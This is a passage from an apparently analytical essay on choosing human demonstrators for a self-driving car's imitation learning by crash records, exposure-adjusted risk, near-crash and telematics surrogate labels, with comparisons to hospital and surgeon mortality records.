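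Filtering could also remove the people with the most practice in a particular condition. Elvik fitted a curve to Swedish figures for driving on snow and ice. On that curve, doubling the distance driven lowers the accident rate per kilometer by 27% but raises the total number of accidents by 45%. If individual drivers follow the same curve, those who drive most on snow are the best at it and the least likely to have a clean record. But the figures are totals for traffic on snowy roads, not records of individual drivers, and the points scatter widely around the curve.

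Drivers at the other extreme avoid difficult driving. Elvik notes that older drivers tend to drive in daytime, in light traffic and on familiar roads, which lowers their accident rate. The filter keeps many of these drivers, but their recordings contain few situations that would be hard for a self-driving car.

Professional drivers have both disadvantages, since they drive long distances and often can't choose when or where. A taxi driver with one crash in 400,000 miles has a recorded rate of 2.5 crashes per million miles. That is below the US average of 3.32, but the filter still drops all of that driver's data. Hospitals face a similar problem when they compare surgeons with different caseloads.

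### Correcting for exposure

Dividing crashes by miles adjusts for exposure, but every driver with no recorded crashes still gets a rate of zero, whether they have driven 500 miles or 500,000. The credibility formula distinguishes between these drivers if it measures exposure in miles instead of years.

Suppose risk per mile has a spread of 0.5 around the US average. After three years without a crash, the occasional driver in the first table has an estimated risk 2% below average, and the professional's is 23% below. If the professional had one crash in those three years, the estimate would instead be 15% above average. The professional would need to drive about 320,000 miles with only that one crash, which would take more than five years of work, to have the same estimated risk as the occasional driver.

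Dividing crashes by miles driven overcorrects, because it assumes that crashes are proportional to miles. Elvik writes that nonlinear risk "completely invalidates" the use of accident rates to control for exposure. A developer who ranks people by crashes per mile will tend to select those who drive mostly on highways, whether or not they drive well.

A better method compares each driver's record with the number of crashes, E, that a typical driver would have had on the same roads at the same times. In the gamma model, a driver with x crashes then has a risk of

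(1 + xC)/(1 + EC)

relative to a typical driver in the same conditions. Take the two equally careful drivers from the example of city streets and highways, and let C be 0.5. After three clean years, this method puts the city driver 4% below average and the driver with the highway miles 7% below. Using miles alone would have given 2% and 9%. The remaining gap is justified, because the second driver had more chances to crash and avoided them all.

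The calculation of E should include road type, time of day and weather. It should not include speed or harsh braking, because those are part of how someone drives, and adjusting for them would remove the differences the developer wants to find. Total mileage is harder to classify. If practice makes people safer, adjusting for mileage hides a real advantage of experienced drivers. But if their advantage comes only from the roads they use, not adjusting gives them credit for those roads.

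Elvik proposes measuring exposure in events, such as lane changes, overtakings and turns at junctions, instead of distance. A company that records video could count these directly. But Elvik expects people to learn from repeated events, so even the risk per event may fall as the number of events grows.

Adjusting for exposure can also change which groups look safe. In Verbelen and colleagues' data, women had 16% fewer claims than comparable men in a model without telematics data, but they also drove 17% less. Once the models included distance, road types and times of day, a driver's sex no longer improved the predictions. A filter on raw claims would have kept proportionally more women, with no evidence that they drove more safely in the same conditions.

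It is unclear how much individuals still differ after a full adjustment. Verbelen and colleagues tested whether drivers varied in risk beyond what their models predicted, and found no significant variation. But they found none in the model without telematics either, which suggests that 1,481 claims were too few to detect it.

All of these corrections require mileage and crash records that cover the same driving. If a company logs 5,000 miles in one car but obtains the driver's full crash record, it will underestimate exposure for anyone who also drives another car. A person filter that uses policies with more than one driver could also drop someone because a spouse or child crashed. About 18% of the observations in the Belgian data came from such policies.

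### Crashes that nobody reports

Police records miss many crashes. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) collected details of 2,299 crashes and, after weighting the answers, estimated that about 30% of crashes go unreported to police, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 1981. Most of the unreported crashes caused only property damage, but in the 1981 survey, 13.5% of respondents in unreported crashes had been injured.

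A broader estimate implies a larger gap. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 23 million vehicles were damaged in 2019, including those in unreported crashes. NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2021) counts 6.76 million police-reported crashes that year. Even at two damaged vehicles per crash, which is probably generous, reported crashes would account for only 13.5 million vehicles, leaving about 40% of the damaged vehicles in crashes the police did not record.

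If every crash had the same chance of going unreported, the label would be weaker but not biased. The filter would wrongly keep drivers whose crashes all went unreported. With 30% of crashes unreported, these drivers would make up about 6% of average drivers with clean records after three years. With 40% unreported, they would make up about 9%.

The chance of a clean record isn't the same for everyone. Suppose two drivers can each expect 0.2 crashes in three years, but one reports every crash and the other settles half of them privately. The first has an 82% chance of a clean record and the second has a 90% chance, so choosing drivers with clean records favors the one who reports less.

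Whether a crash gets recorded also depends on the kind of crash. Someone who slides off an empty road and drives home may be the only witness, and usually has nobody else to blame. Someone hit from behind at a traffic light has to deal with another driver, and so has a reason to want a police report. Records may therefore miss some of the crashes that are most informative about how a person drives, while including others that reveal little. States also set different damage thresholds for reporting, which Blincoe and colleagues tabulate, so the same damage may be reportable in one state but not in another.

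Fault rulings can't correct for unreported crashes, because officers can assign fault only in crashes they know about. Sensors in the demonstrator's car could detect unreported collisions, but only during driving that the company records.

### Claims withheld to protect a discount

Insurance records can include crashes that the police never hear about, but they may miss crashes that drivers pay for themselves. Suppose a driver dents someone's bumper and the repair costs $400. If a claim would raise the driver's premium by $150 a year for three years, paying for the repair privately saves $50. Insurers call this incentive to avoid claims the "hunger for bonus." It is strongest under bonus-malus rules that ignore the size of the claim, because a small dent then costs the driver as much in lost discount as a serious crash.

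In Belgium, Verbelen and colleagues found that drivers whose policies covered only damage to others made 20% fewer at-fault claims than drivers who also had cover for their own cars. They suggest that drivers without this extra cover gain less from reporting an accident and so pay for more of the small ones themselves. At the average claim rate in the data, 78% of drivers with the extra cover would have no at-fault claims on record after three years, compared with 82% of those without it, even if both groups crashed equally often.

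Withholding may not explain the whole 20%. People who expect to have accidents may buy more cover, and people with less cover may drive more carefully because they would have to pay for their own repairs. The models adjust for driving experience, the age of the car and where people drive, but not for caution.

The filter wrongly keeps people who can afford to pay for repairs and have a large discount to protect, while dropping equally careful people who claim for everything. Withholding claims can also make a clean record look more predictive than it is, because people with a discount built up have more reason to hide their next accident. This could have inflated the figures from insurance claims in Canada and Britain. It affects California's accident records less, since those don't depend on claims.

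Employers can create the same incentive. TRL, a British transport research organization, surveyed company-car drivers and asked about rewards for accident-free driving. A company that paid its demonstrators for clean records could expect some of them to stop reporting minor crashes.

Restricting the label to at-fault claims would make this problem worse, because drivers usually lose a discount for those claims and so have the most reason not to file them.

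Some insurance models assume that some people will never make a claim. Guillen and colleagues use one that allows for extra zeros in the claim counts, and they find a larger share of zero claims among people who drive long distances. Verbelen and colleagues reject such models as unrealistic, since no driver has a zero chance of an accident. But claims data alone can't distinguish someone who never has an accident from someone who never reports one.

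### Crashes caused by someone else

Suppose that other people cause half of an average driver's crashes. A driver who never causes a crash can still expect 0.068 police-reported crashes in three years, and has a 6.6% chance of losing a clean record. The person filter drops about 13% of average drivers, and nearly half of those dropped caused no crash. These will mostly be people who drive a lot in heavy traffic, where others have more chances to hit them.

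Fault rulings help most with this error. A filter that used only at-fault crashes would drop 6.6% of average drivers instead of 13%, and would keep everyone whose only crashes were caused by others. In Gebers's California study, records of at-fault accidents predicted later accidents less well than records of all accidents. But the study predicted accidents of every kind and didn't adjust for mileage. Crashes caused by others may predict that total because people who drive a lot in heavy traffic have more of them, and a developer doesn't want to select drivers by how much they drive in traffic.

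Distance driven seems to affect both at-fault and not-at-fault claims. In *Pay-as-you-drive insurance* (2013), Boucher, Pérez-Marín and Santolino studied the two separately and concluded that claims do not rise linearly with distance. Using only at-fault claims therefore doesn't remove the need to correct for exposure.

Drivers can also be careless without being legally at fault. Suppose a driver with the right of way sees a car edging out of a side street, keeps going at full speed and hits it. The police may blame the other driver, although someone more careful would have slowed down. A filter that removes only at-fault drivers keeps this one, and the clone may learn to insist on its right of way. Repeated blameless crashes therefore deserve a closer look. If other people cause half of all crashes, only about five average drivers in 100,000 would have three such crashes in three years by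 chance. Anyone who does probably drives a lot or often fails to avoid crashes when other people make mistakes.

A company with fault rulings can also use not-at-fault crashes to measure exposure. If other drivers hit people roughly at random, a group's not-at-fault crashes reflect how much it drives and in what traffic. Suppose night-shift drivers have 60 at-fault and 60 not-at-fault crashes, while the same number of day-shift drivers have 40 and 30. The night drivers caused more crashes in total but fewer per not-at-fault crash, which suggests that they drive more carefully. This method works only for groups, because most individuals have no crashes of either kind. It also fails if careful drivers are better at avoiding other people's mistakes, because they would then appear to have driven less than they did.

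In many crashes, more than one driver is at fault. One driver may have been speeding while another turned without looking, and a ruling against only one of them clears the other completely. Courts and insurers sometimes divide the blame by percentage, and a developer could use those percentages to count part of a crash against each driver. *Select to Perfect* instead divides responsibility statistically, using Exchange Values, which estimate how a group's results change when one member replaces another.

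## Near misses and telematics scores as substitute labels

Correcting for exposure and fault makes a crash record fairer, but most drivers still have no crashes. A developer who wants to tell these drivers apart needs a substitute label, such as near misses, hard braking or speeding. These events happen often enough to reveal differences between drivers within months, but the differences may have little to do with crashing.

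### Recording near-crashes

Much of the evidence comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit people's cars with cameras and sensors and leave them to drive as usual. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) followed 100 cars around Washington, DC, for 12 to 13 months each, covering about two million miles in total. To capture more crashes, the researchers recruited extra drivers under 25 and people who drove a lot.

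Software flagged any moment when a sensor reading passed a threshold, such as braking at 0.76 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). Trained reviewers then watched the video and sorted the real conflicts by severity. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, including hitting a curb at speed. A near-crash required a rapid evasive maneuver, by the participant or someone else, close to the limits of the vehicle. Milder conflicts counted as incidents. The software couldn't do this alone, because sensor readings in near-crashes looked almost the same as in many harmless situations, so a count of hard braking is a different label from a count of near-crashes.

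The study had complete data for 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. Only 12 of the crashes were in police reports, and 36 were light contacts or tire strikes. At the study's rate of near-crashes, the three million miles in the earlier example would contain about 1,100 near-crashes, compared with about ten police-reported crashes.

Over the year, 64.5% of drivers had no crash of any kind, 16.8% had no near-crash and 7.5% had no event at all. About 5% had 25 or more near-crashes. A filter that required no near-crashes would drop five drivers in six, so a company using this label would have to rank drivers by their near-crash rate instead.

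### How much a frequent label can reveal

The drivers averaged about seven near-crashes each. In the gamma model, a spread in risk of about 1.3 would leave 16.8% of them with none, although some of that spread must come from differences in mileage. With these values, one year of near-crashes has a credibility of 0.90 as a measure of a driver's near-crash risk. One year of police-reported crashes has a credibility of only 0.02 as a measure of crash risk, assuming the US crash rate and a spread of 0.5, close to the California estimate.

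The near-crash record is useful only if the two risks go together. Let ρ be the correlation between drivers' true near-crash rates and their true crash rates. The record accounts for a share Z of the variance in near-crash risk, and near-crash risk accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in crash risk. If the noise in the record is unrelated to crash risk, the record therefore accounts for a share

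ρ²Z

of the variance in crash risk. A three-year record of police-reported crashes accounts for about 6%. One year of near-crashes does better if ρ is above 0.27.

The table shows what a company might gain by keeping the half of drivers with the fewest near-crashes. It uses a spread in crash risk of 0.5 and assumes the risk estimates roughly follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between the two risks (ρ) | Share of variance in crash risk explained | Fall in average crash risk |
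|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 43% |

In California, dropping the 13% of drivers with an accident in three years lowered average accidents by 7%. Filtering by a surrogate label, such as near misses, could lower them much more if the label correlates moderately with crash risk and the company can do without half its drivers. If the correlation were negative, filtering would raise crash risk, as in Russo's formula for surrogate labels.

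The correlation ρ is hard to measure because crash records are noisy. Even if ρ were 1, the correlation between one year's near-crashes and one year's police-reported crashes would be only about 0.14. A weak correlation with crash records is therefore not enough to reject a surrogate.

### Whether near-crashes track crashes

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, proposed that a good surrogate should have the same or similar causes as crashes, and that its frequency should rise and fall with theirs across different settings. They tested both conditions on the 100-Car data.

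Drivers with more near-crashes had more crashes. In a Poisson regression, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected crashes by 1.23. That figure can't hold across the whole range of near-crash counts, since it implies that a driver with 20 near-crashes would have over 60 times as many expected crashes as a driver with none. The result is good evidence that near-crashes and crashes are related, but a poor way to estimate the number of one from the other.

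Near-crashes give the right relative risk if the ratio of near-crashes to crashes is the same in every group being compared. If distraction tripled the crash rate but only doubled the near-crash rate, near-crashes would understate its danger. Guo and colleagues found that the ratio varied with traffic density, road alignment and road surface. They found no significant variation by age, gender, lighting or weather, but they had so few crashes that they could have missed a lot of variation. For every risk factor they examined, adding near-crashes to the crash data lowered the estimated risk but made the estimate more precise.

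The ratio also depends heavily on the type of conflict, as Dingus and colleagues' counts show.

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other vehicle (such as leaving the road) | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| All types | 69 | 761 | 11 |

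Half of all near-crashes involved the vehicle ahead, so a ranking by total near-crashes largely measures how people follow other cars. Single-vehicle conflicts made up 35% of crashes but only 6% of near-crashes, so a driver who often drifts off the road could rank well. A company could weight each type of near-crash by how often it turns into a crash, but 69 crashes are too few to set those weights, and three-quarters of the single-vehicle crashes were very minor.

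Crashes and near-crashes of the same type can also differ. When participants hit the vehicle ahead, it had always stopped, whereas near-crashes were most common when it was still moving. Guo and colleagues found that drivers took evasive action in 5 of 14 crashes with the vehicle ahead and in all 377 near-crashes. They argue that this doesn't undermine near-crashes as a surrogate, because a driver's reaction determines the outcome of a conflict and is not a risk factor for getting into one. The argument is less convincing for choosing demonstrators, because many of the drivers who failed to react were probably looking away, which a developer doesn't want to copy.

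Later work has reached mixed conclusions. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics to check the 100-Car data for bias in how the researchers selected near-crashes. It found a "severe discrepancy" involving near-crashes in which the participant almost hit the vehicle ahead, the most common kind. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* sorted near-crashes by severity, tested whether each level looked more like normal driving or like a safety-critical event, and supported using those of high and moderate severity.

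Only five of the 69 crashes in the 100-Car study involved an injury or an airbag deployment, so the results mainly show how near-crashes relate to minor collisions and provide little evidence about severe crashes.

### Predicting who will crash

A larger study, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded the driving of more than 3,500 volunteers at six U.S. sites. *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019), a pilot project for the Safe-D research center, analyzed six months of driving by 2,458 of them. Its models used age, gender, self-reported crashes and violations, personality questionnaires, and each driver's rate of hard starts, stops and turns. The researchers fitted the models to 1,720 drivers and tested them on the other 738.

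One model, a logistic regression, identified 72% of the test drivers who had a crash or near-crash, and 64% of the drivers it flagged had one. The published figures imply that about 56% of all the test drivers had a crash or near-crash, so the model, which was right 62% of the time, did only slightly better than flagging everyone. A company that dropped every flagged driver would lose 63% of its demonstrators, and 42% of those left would still have had a crash or near-crash.

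When Engström and colleagues tried to predict only crashes, the same kind of model identified none of the test drivers who crashed. A second method, which combines many decision trees, identified 1% of them. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few crashes. They also note that hard braking and cornering reflect aggressive driving, while crashes may have more to do with inattention when something unexpected happens.

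The cutoff may also partly explain the poor result. Only about 20% of the test drivers crashed. If the model flagged only drivers whose predicted chance of crashing was above 50%, the report's example of a cutoff, it could have flagged nobody and still produced a useful ranking, which is all a developer needs.

In *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2021) used models to rank 3,440 SHRP 2 drivers by crash risk. During the study, 810 of them crashed. The AUC of a ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen driver who crashed has a higher predicted risk than one who didn't, so random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model using age, driving history, questionnaires and hours driven had an AUC of 0.742. Adding rates of hard braking, acceleration and cornering raised it to 0.752.

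The gain is small, although hard braking had the largest weight in the model. Hours driven was a close second, so the model partly predicts exposure.

Mao and colleagues got better results by choosing the thresholds for hard braking and the other events to suit a specific goal, such as finding the riskiest 10% of drivers. Of the drivers they identified as the riskiest 10%, 61% had crashed, compared with 54% when they identified them without sensor data. But they searched almost 900,000 combinations of settings and measured the results on all 3,440 drivers, including those they had used to choose the settings, so some of the improvement probably comes from fitting chance patterns. The jump in the best braking threshold, from 0.48 g for finding the riskiest 20% to 0.70 g for the riskiest 10%, also suggests this.

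Even taken at face value, the sensor data would change a filter only slightly. Dropping the riskiest 20% of drivers lowers the share who crashed from 23.5% of all drivers to 16.9% of those who remain if risk is estimated without the sensor data, and to 16.1% if it is estimated with them. Mao and colleagues already had detailed questionnaires, so this comparison understates how much driving data could help a company that knows nothing else about its demonstrators.

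Differences in drivers' near-crash risk last for a while, but less reliably than the high credibility of a year's record suggests. Engström and colleagues split six months of data in two. In the first three months, 25% of drivers accounted for 80% of crashes and near-crashes. Only 40% of this group were still high-risk in the next three months, compared with 18% of the other drivers. Dropping the high-risk group would have lowered the share of high-risk drivers in the second period from 24% to 18%. That is a relative fall of about 1% for each 1% of drivers dropped, roughly twice what the California crash filter achieved, but the outcome here was mostly near-crashes.

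### Building a score from trips

Insurers use telematics data, such as speed and acceleration from a phone or a device in the car, to set premiums. A typical score starts with a signal recorded several times a second. In Mao and colleagues' version, software smooths the signal and groups neighboring readings above a threshold into a single event, so that one hard stop isn't counted more than once. The software then divides the number of events by the hours driven. An insurer can combine several such rates, weighting each by how well it predicts claims.

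The number of events depends heavily on the braking threshold. In the SHRP 2 data, it fell from millions at 0.3 g to a few thousand at 0.65 g. A low threshold counts ordinary stops at traffic lights, while a high one makes events so rare that they are almost as uninformative as crashes. The correlation with crashes was highest at intermediate thresholds.

*A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (Lee, Badescu and Lin, 2026) cites several studies of how telematics improves claim prediction. A developer needs to know where the improvement comes from. In Verbelen and colleagues' Belgian study, for example, it came from how far, where and when people drove, not from habits that a clone could copy.

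One way to include driving style is to extend credibility to several records at once. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 model by Denuit and colleagues as an example of this approach. Suppose a company has three years of police-reported crashes and one year of near-crashes, with the spreads used above and a ρ of 0.5. The best weighted estimate of a driver's crash risk, relative to the average, is then

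1 + 0.37 × (crashes − 0.137) + 0.038 × (near-crashes − 7).

A driver with one crash and half the average number of near-crashes has an estimated risk 18% above average. A driver with no crashes but twice the average number of near-crashes has an estimated risk 21% above average. The person filter would drop the first driver and keep the second. But the weights depend on ρ, which a company has to estimate from crashes or claims.

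Much recent work avoids this step by predicting near misses themselves. Zhang, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events*, studied 354 commercial drivers in Ireland over a year. They counted harsh braking, harsh acceleration, serious speeding and warnings from driver-assistance systems, such as alerts for following too closely. Many weeks had no events of a given kind, more than a Poisson distribution would predict, so they used a zero-inflated model. It assumes that a share π of weeks can have no events and that the rest follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The chance of a week with none is then

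π + (1 − π)e^(−λ).

The model also sorts drivers into groups with similar behavior and fits separate values for each group. It predicted weekly near misses better than simpler models.

Better prediction of near misses is not evidence of better prediction of crashes. At the US rate of police-reported crashes, the fleet's 8.1 million kilometers would produce about 17 crashes, too few to check whether one goes with the other. The event counts also look doubtful. One driver had 3,996 harsh accelerations in a week, each above 6 meters per second squared. That acceleration would take a car from rest to 100 kilometers an hour in under five seconds, which few cars with engines the size of this fleet's can do. Faulty sensors probably produced many of these events, in which case a filter based on them would drop drivers for having a bad device.

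To score a trip, Lee and colleagues first break acceleration into patterns of different durations. They then divide the unusual values into layers, from mildly to extremely rare, and count how often the trip reaches each layer. A gamma model like the one for crashes turns the counts into rates. The score is a weighted sum of these rates, with more weight on rarer behavior.

One driver's trips show why the layers might help. The researchers who collected the data asked the driver to make three motorway trips, driving normally, aggressively and as if drowsy. With a single threshold for hard braking, the normal trip had 41 readings beyond it and the drowsy trip had 31, so the drowsy trip looked safer. But ten of the drowsy trip's readings were in the two most extreme layers, and none of the normal trip's were. Lee and colleagues tested their score on 40 such trips by six drivers. The score distinguished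 the staged styles, but none of the trips was linked to a claim.

| Work | Data | What it predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbelen and colleagues | 10,406 young Belgian drivers | At-fault claims | Distance, roads and times of day helped |
| Mao and colleagues | 3,440 SHRP 2 drivers | Crashes | Hard braking and similar events raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.752 |
| Engström and colleagues | 2,458 SHRP 2 drivers | Crashes | Found almost none of the drivers who crashed |
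| Engström and colleagues | Same drivers | Crashes or near-crashes | 62% of drivers classified correctly, compared with 56% by flagging everyone |
| Zhang and colleagues | 354 Irish fleet drivers | Near misses | Better fit than simpler models |
| Lee and colleagues | 40 staged trips | Driving style | Told normal trips from aggressive and drowsy ones |

### Careful drivers who brake hard

A common objection to these labels is that attentive drivers sometimes have to brake hard because of other drivers' mistakes. Suppose two drivers each get into ten serious conflicts a year. One reacts in time in 99% of them and averages 9.9 near-crashes and 0.1 crashes. The other reacts in time in 90% and averages 9 near-crashes and 1 crash. Ranking drivers by fewest near-crashes would rate the second as safer, even though that driver crashes ten times as often.

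If the second driver also got into twice as many conflicts, he would have 18 near-crashes against the first driver's 9.9, and the ranking would be right. Near-crashes mostly measure how often drivers get into conflicts and barely reflect how well they respond. They work as a surrogate if drivers differ more in how often they get into conflicts than in how well they respond, or if those who get into more conflicts also respond worse.

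The evidence suggests that hard braking is usually a sign of an unsafe driver. *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2009) divided the 100-Car drivers by how often they had crashes and near-crashes. The least safe group had 1,438 per million miles, compared with 195 for the safest. The unsafe drivers also braked, turned and swerved hard more often in ordinary driving, when no conflict was under way, so other people's mistakes can't explain much of the difference. Youth may explain some of it, since the unsafe drivers averaged 27 years old and the safe ones 39.

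Klauer and colleagues show that unsafe drivers also behave differently during ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all the data a clone learns from. Choosing drivers by their near-crash records could therefore change the habits the clone picks up.

A company with video can reduce the problem by separating conflicts by fault. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence (2011) did this for commercial drivers, calculating each driver's rates of at-fault and not-at-fault events per mile. Reviewing clips takes time, but Dingus and colleagues' reviewers could check about 50 an hour.

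Near-crashes are much less suitable for filtering episodes, because many of the clips show recoveries that a clone needs to learn. A company could use near-crashes to decide which people to copy and then keep all of those people's driving, including the near-crashes.

### Drivers who know they are being scored

People may drive differently when they know someone is scoring them. The drivers in Zhang and colleagues' data received feedback and attended coaching every quarter, so their records show how they drove under supervision. The volunteers in the 100-Car study seemed to get used to the cameras within an hour, but Engström and colleagues still left out each driver's first month in case being observed had changed how they drove. Neither study shows how people behave when a score affects their pay or premium.

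Some changes that demonstrators make to raise their scores would do a developer no harm. If they leave longer gaps, for example, the clone learns from recordings of better driving. Changes that raise the score without making the driving safer are a problem. A driver might avoid a hard-braking event by continuing through a light that is turning red, which would improve the score but teach the clone to run lights.

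*From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) shows how much a score can differ from the real outcome. The study used 98,058 synthetic telematics policies to generate advice for policyholders on lowering their predicted risk. Following the advice always lowered the model's prediction as intended. But at a confidence level of 80%, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations, depending on the method, were reliable enough to expect the actual outcome to meet the target. The model had learned which characteristics are associated with claims, and changing one of them need not change the risk.

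A company can limit this problem by scoring trips people made before they knew about the score. It could also keep the formula private, or check whether drivers whose scores improve also improve on measures the score leaves out.

### Testing a surrogate

The most direct test would be to score drivers in one period and count their crashes in the next. The company should fix the thresholds and weights beforehand, preferably using data from other drivers, to avoid the problem in Mao and colleagues' search. It should then adjust the later crash counts for exposure. The type of car also matters. In the 100-Car study, people who switched between their own car and a leased one had more events per mile in the leased car.

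The company also gains nothing from a surrogate such as near-crash counts if data that is easier to collect, such as age, mileage and past claims, already identifies the same drivers. To test this, the company can take two filters that keep the same amount of driving, one with the surrogate and one without, and compare them on later at-fault crashes. Separate results for each type of crash would show whether the surrogate works only for conflicts with the vehicle ahead.

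Such a test needs many drivers. Suppose the better-scoring half of drivers has 20% fewer crashes than the other half. The company would need records of about 640 crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table converts that number to driving time at average US rates.

| Outcome | Driver-years needed |
|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 14,000 |
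| Injury crashes | 50,000 |
| Fatal crashes | 2.8 million |

Counting only at-fault crashes would roughly double these numbers if other people cause half of all crashes. A large insurer or a company with tens of thousands of connected cars could run the test for police-reported crashes within a year. Comparing two filters would take more data, because they would keep many of the same drivers. For fatal crashes, even a large company would have to assume that a surrogate that predicts injuries also predicts deaths.

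## Evidence from surgeons and hospitals

Surgery offers a more direct test of selecting by clean records. Deaths after some operations are common enough that researchers can pick the hospitals with none and see how patients there do the following year. Hospitals also record how many operations they perform, which measures exposure to risk as mileage does for drivers.

### Hospitals with no deaths

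Dimick and Welch (2008), in *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, used national data from Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, to study five operations with death rates above 4%. For each operation, they found the hospitals where no patient had died in the hospital or within 30 days of surgery from 1997 to 1999. They then compared those hospitals' death rates in 2000 with the rates at all other hospitals, adjusting the relative risks for differences between patients.

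| Operation | Death rate in 2000, hospitals with no earlier deaths | Death rate in 2000, other hospitals | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.81 (0.61–1.04) |
| Colon cancer | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.96 (0.80–1.15) |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1.09 (0.92–1.29) |
| Pancreatic cancer | 11.2% | 8.7% | 1.29 (1.04–1.59) |

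The difference was statistically significant only for pancreatic cancer surgery, where hospitals with clean records did worse. For the other four operations, the confidence intervals include a modest advantage for hospitals with clean records. Still, a clean record predicted less of an advantage for hospitals than for California drivers, among whom those with three clean years later had about 37% fewer accidents than those with an accident on record. One reason is that the hospital figures are rates per operation, while the California figures are per driver.

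Low caseloads probably explain much of the paradox. Hospitals with no deaths had performed fewer of all five operations, according to MDedge's *Hospitals With Zero Mortality For a Procedure Had Fewer Cases*. They had performed only a quarter as many colon cancer operations, a surgeon notes in Respectful Insolence's *Surgery* (2008). A hospital could qualify as having no deaths with a single operation if the patient survived.

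Suppose one hospital performs 4 pancreatic operations in three years with a true death rate of 12%, and another performs 40 with a true death rate of 6%. The first has a 60% chance of having no deaths, and the second has an 8% chance. If we keep only hospitals with no deaths, we are about seven times as likely to keep the first, even though its death rate is twice as high. If hospitals that rarely perform a difficult operation also tend to do it worse, this method can favor hospitals that provide worse care.

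A better approach also uses caseload as evidence. Dimick, Staiger and colleagues (2009), in *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital*, combined each hospital's deaths with its caseload for six operations. The combination predicted later death rates better than either measure alone. The credibility formula can produce such a measure if the group average is the average death rate of hospitals with similar caseloads.

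*Using Mixed-Methods Research to Address Stagnant Operative Mortality Rates* describes a children's heart surgery program that had a period with no operative deaths and then 11 deaths between July 2024 and June 2025. The patients who died resembled those who had died before the period without deaths. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but a single program does not replicate Dimick and Welch's study.

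### How many operations it takes

Death rates are also a poor way to find dangerous hospitals. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated how many operations a hospital must perform before a death rate twice the national average could be detected. For heart bypass surgery the number was 219, and 90% of hospitals performed that many. For hip replacement, where deaths are much rarer, it was 2,668, and fewer than 1% of hospitals did. The share of hospitals with enough cases was 33% for brain surgery through the skull, 25% for children's heart surgery, 8% for aortic aneurysm repair, 2% for pancreatic surgery and 1% for removal of the esophagus.

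A test's ability to detect a high death rate depends on the expected number of deaths. If a hospital would have ten deaths at the average rate, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 84% chance of detecting a rate twice as high.

Individual surgeons have fewer cases than hospitals. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarizes a study by Walker and colleagues, who checked whether the surgeon death rates England began publishing that year could identify poor performers. Heart surgeons performed about 100 operations a year, but bowel cancer surgeons typically performed about 10. The typical bowel cancer surgeon would have needed ten times as many cases a year for the death rates to identify even 60% of the poor performers. With three years of data, about three-quarters of surgeons had enough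 heart or hip fracture operations to meet that 60% threshold, compared with 17% for bowel cancer and 9% for cancers of the esophagus and stomach. The researchers warned of "false complacency" about surgeons whose records looked acceptable.

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, repeated the exercise with UK data from 2010 to 2014. The next table shows the chance that a surgeon has no deaths on record, based on the paper's death rates and typical caseloads.

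| Operation | Average death rate | Typical cases per surgeon | No deaths, average surgeon | No deaths, surgeon with triple the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | 19% | 0.6% |
| Aortic aneurysm | 2.2% | 32 | 49% | 11% |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | 82% | 56% |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | 95% | 85% |

A driver's three-year crash record falls between the last two rows. An average driver can expect 0.14 police-reported crashes, while an average surgeon can expect 0.19 deaths from hip replacements or 0.06 from thyroid operations.

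In colon cancer surgery, 55 operations without a death are good evidence that a surgeon isn't dangerous. But surgeons' caseloads ranged from 3 to 237. At the average death rate, a surgeon with 3 cases has a 91% chance of having no deaths, and one with 237 has less than a 0.1% chance.

Harrison and colleagues estimate that 55 colon operations give only about a 20% chance of flagging a surgeon with triple the average death rate. That figure seems to depend on a strict cutoff that flags a surgeon with 55 cases only after seven deaths. Flagging surgeons at five deaths would catch 56% of those with the tripled rate and wrongly flag 2.4% of average surgeons. Changing the cutoff would not solve the problem in thyroid surgery, because few surgeons would perform enough operations in a career to reveal even five times the average death rate.

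Records predict results where caseloads are large. New York publishes death rates for heart bypass surgery. According to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006), patients who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. As with no-claims discounts, comparing the best with the worst makes the benefit look larger.

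### What malpractice claims reveal

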